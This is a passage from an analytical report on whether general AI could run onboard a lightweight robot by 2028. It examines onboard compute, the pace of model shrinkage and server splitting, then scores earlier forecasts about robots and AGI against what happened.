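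This would be a serious obstacle if an AGI had to control every joint itself, but it can leave balance and grip to a robot policy. Berman and colleagues found that current models can't control a humanoid without such a policy. They also expect delays to matter much less for an arm fixed to a bench, because it can't fall over while it waits. With a policy controlling movement, the large model only has to be fast enough to choose the next step. A delay of several seconds is fine for sorting laundry but risky when a child runs into the kitchen, so the robot also needs a fast way to stop that doesn't depend on the large model.

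### What already runs on board

Robot policies are much smaller than frontier language models, and several already run on robots. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on a data-centre chip, but the model's two networks have only about 4.9 billion weights in total, which take up 10 GB at 16 bits. For each new set of movements, Thor would read the large network's weights once and those of the smaller network, the action expert, five times. This would take about 60 milliseconds, and the robot needs a new set only every 300 to 500 milliseconds. Processing the camera images would take additional time, but the model looks small enough to run on board.

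NVIDIA designed its 4-billion-parameter model Cosmos 3 Edge to run on the robot itself. The company says developers can adapt it to a particular robot and its sensors in about a day and then run it on a Thor, where it interprets camera images and generates actions in real time. NVIDIA sells both the model and the computer, and its announcement includes no success rates.

Helix, the system Figure announced for its humanoids in February 2025, uses two neural networks. A 7-billion-parameter network interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and an 80-million-parameter network turns its output into movements 200 times a second. Figure says both run on low-power processors inside the robot. Figure's humanoids weigh well over 40 kg, but running the same networks on a lighter robot would not be much harder.

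Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its first onboard vision-language-action (VLA) model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, in June 2025. It works without a data network and scores nearly as high as the company's cloud model, according to McKay, in *Google Announces On-Device Gemini Robotics Model*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* reports a delay of 250 milliseconds from perception to action. However, the article describes a large "backbone" and a "local" decoder, so the figure may be for the cloud version, which runs only the decoder on the robot.

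The second version came out in July 2026 and needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists it as available only to trusted testers and gives no size or speed. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the onboard model leaves the planning of longer tasks to a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which developers reach through Google's online services. Parada credits control of a whole humanoid to the main Gemini Robotics 2 model, and describes the onboard model only as adapting to new two-armed robots.

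Companies have therefore shown that a policy can run on a robot. Helix, the largest of these policies with a published size, has less than a hundredth of Large 4's parameters, and no one claims it could do a skilled person's computer work.

### How quickly models are shrinking

Optimists expect small models to catch up with today's large ones by 2028. Their main evidence is the "densing law", which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, based on a measure they call capability density:

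density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has

If a 2-billion-parameter model scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3. To find the reference sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained a series of small models and measured how their prediction errors fell as they grew. They then used larger open models to work out what benchmark score to expect from a given error. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density ρ rose over time t according to:

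ln(ρ) = At + B

The growth rate, A, was about 0.007 per day, so density doubled about every 99 days, or 3.3 months. A later version of the study covered 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

If the trend continued from the release of Large 4's weights in late October 2026, models with the same scores would shrink as follows. The speeds assume that the active parameters shrink in proportion.

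| Halvings | Memory at 4 bits | Highest speed at 273 GB/s | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 525 GB | 11 tokens a second | October 2026 |
| 1 | 263 GB | 22 | February 2027 |
| 2 | 131 GB | 45 | May 2027 |
| 3 | 66 GB | 89 | September 2027 |
| 4 | 33 GB | 178 | December 2027 |
| 5 | 16 GB | 357 | April 2028 |

After two halvings, the model would almost fit in the memory of a 128 GB Thor. A third halving would leave room for everything else the robot needs in memory, and would still come before the strict deadline of 1 January 2028.

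There are three reasons to be careful with this schedule. It extends a trend well beyond its last data point, in April 2025. The largest reference model that Xiao and colleagues trained had only 0.8 billion parameters, so applying their measure to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating to a model more than 1,000 times larger. The team also develops small models for phones and other devices, and some of its members work for a company in that business, so the team benefits if people believe in the trend.

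Compression isn't an easy way to save more memory either. The 525 GB figure is already for 4-bit weights; at 16 bits, Large 4 would need 2,100 GB. Going down to 2 bits would at most halve the memory again, probably with a much greater loss of accuracy. Developers can also prune a model by removing weights, or distil it by training a small model to imitate a large one. But Xiao and colleagues found that the usual pruning and distillation methods tend to produce models with lower density than the originals. The fast progress in their data came mostly from training better small models, which takes more time and money than compressing a finished one.

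A bigger problem is that Large 4 isn't an AGI. Mistral says the model has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's general index, but Chinese open models score higher, and the best closed models are further ahead. To satisfy the strict version, a company has to build an AGI and then get it, or an equally capable successor, into a robot. Three halvings at 3.5 months each take 10.5 months, so an AGI of Large 4's size would have to exist by mid-February 2027 to fit on a single Thor by 1 January 2028.

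An AGI could easily be larger than Large 4. Researchers can estimate the size of a model whose developer keeps it secret by counting how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. This method first gave an estimate of about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two reviewers, Benjamin and Lawrence, corrected problems in the scoring and removed ambiguous questions, which lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They think such a large change suggests the method is unreliable, so neither estimate deserves much trust. A model with 1.5 to 9.7 trillion parameters would have to halve in size three to six times to fit comfortably on a Thor, which would take about 10 to 21 months. A laboratory might shorten the wait by designing its first AGI to be small, but the most capable models so far have usually been large.

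### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

The densing law measures scores on five benchmarks, and a small model could match a large one on those without matching it on everything else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which introduced the fact-counting method, gives the clearest reason to expect this. A model can learn a better way to reason and use it on many problems, so developers can fit more reasoning into the same number of parameters. But a model can't use reasoning to work out the year a little-known college opened. It has to store that fact, and earlier research suggests that it can store only about 2 to 4 bits of such facts per parameter.

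Li used 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity to test whether the densing law applies to facts. If it did, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models with known release dates, the increase was only 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), so new models answered about as many questions on obscure facts correctly as old ones of the same size.

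Benjamin and Lawrence were very critical of Li's work. They judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong and found that his code did not follow the scoring method in the paper. Yet this result held up in every check they ran on an earlier version of the data. They do reject Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, arguing that the law was never meant to cover memory for facts, which seems right. They also call the original densing study "very suspect", but don't explain why.

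If smaller models can retain skills but not facts, a model small enough for a Thor in 2028 might reason as well as Large 4 but contain much less knowledge. That may not matter much for a robot, which could keep manuals and an encyclopedia on a drive and look things up, even offline. NVIDIA already includes a 1 TB drive in the Thor developer kit, about eight times the size of the module's memory. Looking things up works when the robot can detect that it lacks information, such as how to reset an unfamiliar boiler, but less well when it has no sign of a problem, for example when a worktop that vinegar would damage looks like ordinary stone.

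Models with equal scores on the five benchmarks could also differ in skills that the benchmarks don't measure. The benchmarks consist of short, self-contained problems, whereas an AGI would have to do long jobs and deal with surprises. Unfamiliar work could hurt a small language model more than a large one, just as altered scenes hurt VLAs on LIBERO. Researchers could check this by pairing old large models with new small ones that have equal benchmark scores, then measuring each model's time horizon on tasks written afterwards. Matching horizons would make the table of halvings much more convincing. If the small models had much shorter horizons, the size needed for a given level of general ability would be falling more slowly than the densing law suggests.

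### Better chips, or more of them

Hardware improves more slowly than the models. Thor's predecessor, the Jetson Orin, had up to 64 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of about 205 GB a second. Thor doubled the memory but raised the bandwidth by only a third. If a successor doubled the memory again before 2028, it would hold a 256 GB model, so the model's size would have to halve one fewer time to fit.

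The next modules NVIDIA has announced, the T3000 and T2000, have less memory than Thor. They are due in the first quarter of 2027 with 32 GB and 16 GB. The T3000 keeps Thor's memory bandwidth of 273 GB a second at about half the power, and NVIDIA recommends it as a way to reduce costs while memory is expensive. NVIDIA also reports that the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut their software's memory use by up to 15 GB. Instead of using the freed memory to run a larger model, they switched from a 64 GB Orin to a 32 GB one.

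Price helps explain this. The Thor developer kit costs $3,499, while Unitree's entire R1 Air robot was listed at $4,900. A company selling cheap humanoids has little reason to put 128 GB of memory in each one if a 5-billion-parameter policy is good enough.

But the strict version needs only one robot design, however expensive, so designers could add more computers. Five Thor modules would have 640 GB of memory, enough for Large 4 at 4 bits without shrinking the model. As developer kits they would cost about $17,500. At full power they would draw 650 watts, so the G1's battery would last about half an hour. The model would produce between 11 and 56 tokens a second, depending on how efficiently the modules ran in parallel. The robot would be hot and impractical, and its designers would have to find space and weight for the boards, but nothing obvious in these figures makes it impossible. Someone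 who had a trillion-parameter AGI in 2027 and was willing to accept these drawbacks could probably build a prototype 40 kg robot with the AGI running inside it.

The model's owner would also have to agree to put its weights on the robot. A model's weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a robot is much easier to steal or take apart than a data centre. Mistral lets anyone download Large 4, but the companies with the strongest models keep their weights on servers they control.

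### Comparisons with the brain

Another argument for onboard AGI is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on roughly 20 watts, less than Thor's minimum power draw. General intelligence in a lightweight body is therefore physically possible, though engineers may not be able to build it with the chips of 2028.

Some researchers have tried to answer this question by estimating how much computation the brain does. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. His plausible range ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, a factor of 10,000. Thor's advertised peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that a robot can already carry as much computing power as the brain has.

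Comparing memory gives a very different answer. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing one 4-bit number for each would take 50,000 GB, the memory of about 390 Thors. At most one of these two comparisons can be a good guide to the hardware an AGI needs. Thor's 2,070 trillion operations also aren't equivalent to those in Carlsmith's estimate, because they are very low-precision and the advertised total assumes a shortcut that skips some calculations involving zeros.

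More importantly, even if 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, developers still have to find a program that uses them as well as a brain does. Thor's main bottleneck is also that it has to fetch 24.5 GB of weights from a separate memory for every word. The brain avoids this because its synapses both store information and help to process it.

### Splitting the work between the robot and a server

Most of these problems disappear if only the fast part of the system has to run on the robot. A small policy on board runs many times a second and handles balance, grip and emergency stops. Every few seconds, a large model on a server processes the camera images and sends an instruction for the next step, such as "put the cup in the sink". The policy carries it out, and the large model checks the result.

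In Google's system, the reasoning model ER 2 receives the request, monitors the room and plans the steps. It sends each step to a VLA, which produces the movements. If a step fails, ER 2 tries another approach. Parada says ER 2 can now manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Google's announcement gives no success rate for these longer tasks, so Parada's claim is better evidence that the design works than that it works reliably.

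Network delay is a much bigger problem for the policy than for the planner. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 km away takes at least 10 milliseconds. A robot that controls its joints 83 times a second has only 12 milliseconds for each command, so the round trip uses most of that time before the server has done any work. For a planner that takes several seconds to answer, a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters.

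A lost connection matters more, because the onboard policy can't plan the next step, though it can keep the robot upright and perhaps finish the current one. A robot folding a towel can simply stop, but one carrying a pan of hot oil needs enough judgement on board to put the pan somewhere safe. A remote planner also means sending pictures of the inside of someone's home to a company's servers, which some owners won't accept.

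An owner could run the large model on a computer in the house and connect the robot to it over the home wireless network. The robot would then not need an internet connection, and its camera images would stay in the house. The computer could draw power from the wall and have as much memory as the owner could afford. This may be the most sensible arrangement for housework, although the robot would lose access to the model when it left the building.

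Running the model on a server, whether in a cupboard or a data centre, meets the loose version's computation requirement but fails the strict version's, however quickly the server responds. A robot could split the work between a planner and a policy and still pass the strict version if both ran onboard, as they do in Figure's Helix, but the planner would then have to be the AGI. Without a network connection, a robot with a good onboard policy can still fold shirts today, but it can't reach the only models that come close to doing a paralegal's job.

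## How earlier forecasts about robots and general AI turned out

Since at least 1965, people have been predicting machines that can do any human job, so the 2028 forecast can be compared with earlier ones. A fair comparison requires judging each old forecast by its own wording and date, and counting those that were too cautious as well as those that were too hopeful.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

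Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster stated, and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen scores 0.81, while one who gives it 10% scores 0.01. A 50% forecast, such as Shane Legg's even odds on AGI by 2028, scores 0.25 whatever happens. Only an average over many forecasts could show how good his judgement is.

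Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest (best) when p = q. But a forecast gets the same score whether the event happens a week after the deadline or never, unless the forecaster also gave probabilities for later dates.

A forecast can't be scored unless it defines success. Wang Qian of X Square Robot, for example, expects a breakthrough on the scale of GPT within about a year, but in November 2027 he and a critic could watch the same robot and disagree about whether the breakthrough had come. Forecasts that use words instead of numbers are also hard to score, because "probably" could mean 55% or 90%. If the forecast turns out wrong, its Brier score would be 0.30 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. Most of the famous forecasts about robots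 and AGI don't give probabilities, so we can only mark them right or wrong.

### Simon and Moravec

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. That included physical work, and the forecast had not come true by 1985. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction.

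The roboticist Hans Moravec expected slower progress. In his book *Robot* and a *Scientific American* article, both from the late 1990s, he described four generations of robots, about ten years apart. By 2010, robots as big as people, with minds more like a lizard's, would do simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting and taking out the rubbish. The 2020 generation would learn from experience, roughly as a mouse does. The 2030 generation would plan by imagining the results of their actions, as monkeys can, and the 2040 generation would reason like people.

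The first two stages of Moravec's forecast did not arrive on time. Millions of homes had robot vacuum cleaners by 2010, but these could only vacuum, and in 2020 nobody could buy a household robot that learned new chores from experience. The dates for the other two stages are still in the future. Even if Moravec is right about 2040, the forecast of a general intelligence in a robot by 2028 would be 12 years too early.

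Moravec based his dates on computing power. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second and expected robots to have that much computing power by 2040. NVIDIA's Thor is already rated at twenty times that speed, although each of its low-precision operations does much less than the instructions he meant. Robots seem to have gained the hardware sooner than he expected but are taking longer to gain the skills, which is a reason to distrust any schedule based on hardware alone.

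### Musk and Huang

Elon Musk has made so many dated forecasts that they form a small record of their own.

| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| August 2021 | A prototype of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, probably in the next year | End of 2022 | Came true in September 2022 |
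| September 2022 | Optimus on sale within three to five years, probably for under $20,000 | September 2027 at the latest | Open |
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed on any ordinary reading |
| July 2024 | Useful Optimus robots in low production for Tesla's own use | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies, "hopefully" | End of 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
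| January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots built and doing useful things | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 | Open |

Only the prototype forecast came true. In January 2026, Musk confirmed two of the misses by telling investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. At about that time, *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a robotics newsletter, linked to reports that a production-ready Optimus was coming soon and that Tesla planned to convert part of its car-making capacity at Fremont to making the robot. At that stage, Tesla was very unlikely to be supplying large numbers of robots to other firms by December.

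Unitree already lists humanoids at far below $20,000, so Musk was right that they could be this cheap. But his price forecast was for Optimus, and in January 2026 he expected Tesla to start selling it to the public by the end of 2027.

Musk's forecasts about driverless cars have also been too optimistic. In 2025 he said he wanted Tesla's robotaxi service to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that it was operating in none of those cities when the year ended. In October 2025 Musk also announced that the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. By November the plan was to double the original fleet of 30 to 60.

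Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, made the boldest recent forecast about robots. At the CES trade show in January 2026, someone asked him when robots would have human-level abilities, and he replied, "This year." The deadline for his forecast is 31 December 2026, but he didn't name a test for human-level abilities.

If running counts, he has already won. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). It then crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish line, as several other runners did. The robotics professor Jonathan Roberts reports that another robot ran 400 metres in 39.7 seconds, over three seconds faster than the men's world record. He finds the practical half of the programme more interesting than the half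 copied from human sport, and the robots did worse in the practical half. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) highlights their struggle to hammer nails.

Most people who heard Huang probably thought he meant something much broader than sprinting. On that reading, his forecast will almost certainly prove wrong in a few weeks. When researchers gave a physical robot open-ended household jobs this year, the best system scored 6 out of 100.

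### Brooks's dates and his own grades

Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In mid-2026 he graded several more in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some ahead of their dates. The predictions below are the ones about robots and intelligent agents that bear most closely on the 2028 forecast.

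| Capability | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet, so the product dates are "in real danger" |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct |
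| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to just inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Correct |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

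Brooks's record is good, and it looks even better beside Musk's. But "no earlier than 2028" is a very safe forecast, because it will be wrong only if the robot arrives before then. Brooks's statement that he was right about elder care therefore shows that progress wasn't faster than he expected, but not how much slower it was. By his own account it was a lot slower, because in 2018 he had assumed that someone would pay for the basic research and nobody did.

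The conversational agent is one of the few items for which he predicted when something would happen, and he marks that prediction wrong. He says ChatGPT met half of the description because it doesn't fall into recognisable patterns, but it had no lasting memory beyond the text it was given. A more lenient grader might accept later chatbots that save notes from earlier conversations.

Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis is harder to judge. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling such rides in San Francisco in 2024. On a plain reading, the service arrived about eight years before the earliest date he thought possible.

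He concedes that Waymo appears to have delivered self-driving taxis, but argues that the technology isn't what the companies promised, because people still help the cars. Customer agents deal with problems that passengers report, remote staff tell stuck cars what to do, and gig workers go out to shut doors passengers leave open. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests for checks at dark traffic lights that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

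These are serious points about cost and reliability, but Brooks also says he will count cars like Waymo's, even with remote help, when he grades his prediction about services in 50 cities. If he also counted them for his 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it as a clear miss. People would probably have the same dispute over whether to count a home robot that appeared in 2028 but relied on a team of remote helpers.

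He also graded the elder-care and parcel items 18 months early, reasoning that there had been no real visible progress for at least eight of the ten years he allowed. He is very likely right, but these grades are new forecasts rather than results, and visible progress can come suddenly. The robot that won Beijing's half marathon in 2025 took two hours and 40 minutes, and a year later Lightning finished in less than a third of that time.

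### The household tasks that fell in three months

The best-known overly cautious forecast about robots came from Benjie Holson, Brooks's colleague. In September 2025 he published the Robot Olympics, a set of 15 household tasks with bronze, silver and gold medals in each of five events, and filmed himself doing them. The tasks included turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. A robot had to do the task autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and take no more than ten times as long as he did.

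Holson told Scientific American that he had expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. Robots completed nearly all of them in the first three months. Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the post in which he set a second, harder list, that this was about 15 months faster than he had expected.

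Holson's original post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, gave dates for only a few tasks. He expected a robot to get through a door with a round knob by December 2025, and IHMC Robotics had claimed that medal by mid-October. He thought hanging up a man's dress shirt was three to ten years away, and that medal was still unclaimed when he published his second list. The 18-month figure comes from his later recollection. There is no reason to doubt it, but it wasn't in the original post, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

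He was more clearly wrong about what the tasks would require. He had chosen tasks he thought robots with only cameras and simple grippers couldn't do, and he expected that spreading peanut butter or inserting a key would need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. Wrist cameras let the robot see the knife bend and the bread squash, and it seems to judge the force from that.

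Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. The 11 seem to include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool because its gripper couldn't. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) says this broke the rules and doesn't count it, which leaves ten. In the key task, the robot picked the key up from a table. The original task had someone drop a keyring into the robot's hand, and Holson still lists that version as unclaimed. For some tasks, the company used arms fixed in place.

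The company had also trained the robots for each task by collecting new demonstrations, under nine hours of them for most tasks, and tuning its model on them. Even then, the robots succeeded only about half the time, although they got 72% of the way through a task on average. A comparison model that had the same tuning but no earlier training on robot data completed no tasks and averaged 9% progress. The earlier training therefore helped a great deal, but the result shows how quickly a developer can teach a robot a chore chosen in advance, while the 2028 forecast is about chores that nobody has specified.

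Other companies have since caught up. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era had a robot peel an orange with its bare hands, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence had managed with the tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Holson's second list includes catching an egg, putting a cover on a duvet and hammering a nail flush with the wood. Hammering nails was also one of the robots' weak points at the Beijing games in August, so at least one of the new tasks has stayed unsolved longer than most of the old ones did. Holson says he is less confident in his guesses than he used to be.

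### What the surveys expected

Forecasts about computer work have also often been too slow. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of its panel of AI experts, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That took a few months, when the median forecast had allowed about five years. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

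The institute found an even larger error in a forecasting tournament it held in 2022. Specialists in AI gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. The Brier scores are 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters, both worse than the score for giving a 90% chance to an event that didn't happen.

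Surveys by the research group AI Impacts asked the same people about digital and physical tasks, so their forecasts for the two can be compared. The first survey, in 2016, drew answers from 352 machine learning researchers, about a fifth of those invited. They estimated when AI could feasibly reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the median dates. Those for the three physical milestones are below, with two digital ones for comparison.

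| Milestone | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee | Mid-2021 | Not reached by December 2026 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | 2026 | No known demonstration |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2026 | Pace reached in April 2026, on a prepared course |
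| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 2026 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |

Robots can fold shirts, but a shop employee folds one in a few seconds and gets it right nearly every time. The robot that struggled with a T-shirt in Beijing in August fell far short of that. The researchers' predicted date for laundry is already wrong by more than five years.

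Robots did very well at running. In 2021 the two-legged robot Cassie completed an outdoor 5 km run, which few people noticed. In April 2026 Lightning ran a half-marathon at an average of just under 12 minutes per 5 km, despite hitting a barricade and waiting for its handlers to stand it up again. The best human runners need more than 12.5 minutes for a single 5 km race.

A strict judge could still decide not to count Lightning's run, because the course was premapped and people remotely piloted 62% of the entries in that race. The survey's published analysis combined the answers differently, which puts the median nearer to 2028. With either method, the experts' median was within a couple of years of the run.

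Alan Fern, who helped develop Cassie, credits engineering and investment for how much faster robots got between the two Beijing races, Scientific American reports. He says the basic method of training them in simulation had not changed. That method is much less reliable for handling objects, which helps explain why robots could run roughly when forecasters expected but are behind schedule on doing laundry.

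*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 that asked similar questions. The median researcher gave a 50% chance of a robot that folds laundry within 10 years and one that assembles LEGO within nine, or by about 2029 and 2028. The laundry date was more than seven years later than in the survey taken three years before. Fewer than 20 people answered each question, and their estimates for LEGO ranged from two years to 100, so these medians are a poor guide.

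Forecasts for general AI, by contrast, have moved earlier. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey of a similar group the year before. Because the forecasts changed so much in a year, the researchers probably knew little about whether general AI would arrive early or late.

### Whether AI is always twenty years away

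In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as recent ones. They also found that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, which suggested that experts had no special knowledge of when it would arrive.

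Part of this was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column about the kind of argument behind each prediction, such as an appeal to expert authority, as one about the person who made it. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by profession, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. That may be because they know more about it, or because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it.

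The predicted dates still cluster after the correction, but this is little evidence of their accuracy, because most of the 95 predictions hadn't reached their deadlines in 2012. The clustering is also of little use for judging claims about 2028, because robot makers who promise a breakthrough in one to two years haven't set distant deadlines. Anyone will be able to check most of their claims by the end of 2028.

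### Choosing a fair comparison

A critic of the 2028 forecast could cite six earlier dated forecasts of machines doing real physical work, none of which came true: Simon's for 1985, Moravec's for 2010 and 2020, Musk's two for Optimus in 2025, and his plan for robotaxis in six more cities. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate a rate from few cases, adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives the next such forecast a 1 in 8 chance of coming true.

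That number is very weak evidence. Even if 30% of such forecasts came true in the long run, six in a row would fail about 12% of the time. One man made three of the six within about a year, so they are hardly independent. The forecasts also differ in difficulty, since building several thousand useful factory robots would be a much smaller achievement than putting general intelligence in a robot.

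Another problem is that these six forecasts are in the list because people remember them. Simon's is famous for being wrong, and writers on AI have repeated it for decades. A roboticist who predicted in 1995 that robots would be vacuuming floors within ten years would have been right, but few people would quote that prediction today. Public forecasts also seem to be biased toward early dates. AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a date for human-level AI in public tend to give an earlier one than people who answer a survey, although it estimated the difference at less than a decade.

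The remedy is to use complete lists published before the results were known, such as Brooks's list, Holson's tasks and the survey milestones. Together, these are less one-sided than the famous failures. None of the robots on Brooks's list arrived early, though driverless taxis did. Robots completed nearly all of Holson's tasks early. Of the three physical milestones in the AI Impacts survey, one was reached roughly on time, and the other two are late or have not been demonstrated.

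Forecasters have tended to be too cautious about digital tasks and too hopeful about physical ones, but there are exceptions to both. Physical Intelligence explains the tendency by Moravec's paradox, in which tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, because nobody has written down how to clean a greasy pan. The digital forecasts that proved too slow were about benchmarks, while Musk's forecasts of AI smarter than any human, which were also digital, set dates that were too early. Robots also beat expectations on most of Holson's chores.

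These cases divide better by how broad the predicted ability was. Forecasts have tended to put particular tasks too late and broad abilities too early. Developers could collect data for a particular task, such as a mathematics exam or using a dog-waste bag, and practise it, whereas a broad ability has to work in whatever situation comes up. The 2028 forecast is for about the broadest ability there is. Laundry folding is an exception to the pattern because it is a particular task that is still behind its forecast, perhaps because the survey also required a shop worker's speed.

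How a forecast turns out also depends on which stage of development it predicts. Musk delivered a prototype on time but missed his date for useful robots. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Brooks describes a 2019 film in which a humanoid climbs out of a van and carries a parcel to a doorstep, and says that seven years later robots are not much closer to doing this for real. Wide use takes longer still. He cites the head of one humanoid company who expects the machines to be in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million homes, whereas JPMorgan expects worldwide shipments of 1.75 million that year.

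The 2028 forecast requires only one dependable design, which is more than a demonstration but less than a product. Waymo took 11 years to go from its first drives on public roads to a driverless service open to anyone in part of Phoenix, in 2020. A household robot might be developed faster, since dropping a plate is far less serious than crashing a car and developers now have much better models to start from. But it would have to make the same progress in about two years, starting from demonstrations that Holson thinks might still fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

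## Current probability forecasts and how the conditions combine

No forecaster appears to have published a probability that AGI will run on lightweight robots by 2028, but many have published dates for parts of that forecast. Most of these dates are for AI that can do work on a computer. The forecasters' median dates range from 2027 to 2050 because they define AGI differently and disagree about the speed of progress.

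### The two Metaculus questions

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and only the harder one involves a robot. About 1,800 people have answered the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020). It requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test and work out what the pronouns mean in at least 90% of a set of tricky sentences. The system must also match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

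The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, gives the criteria in full:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio as well as text, against judges who are trying to unmask it.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%.
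- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.
- Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.

The median dates for both questions have moved a lot in a year.

| Date of the copy | Weakly general system | First general system | Gap |
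|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
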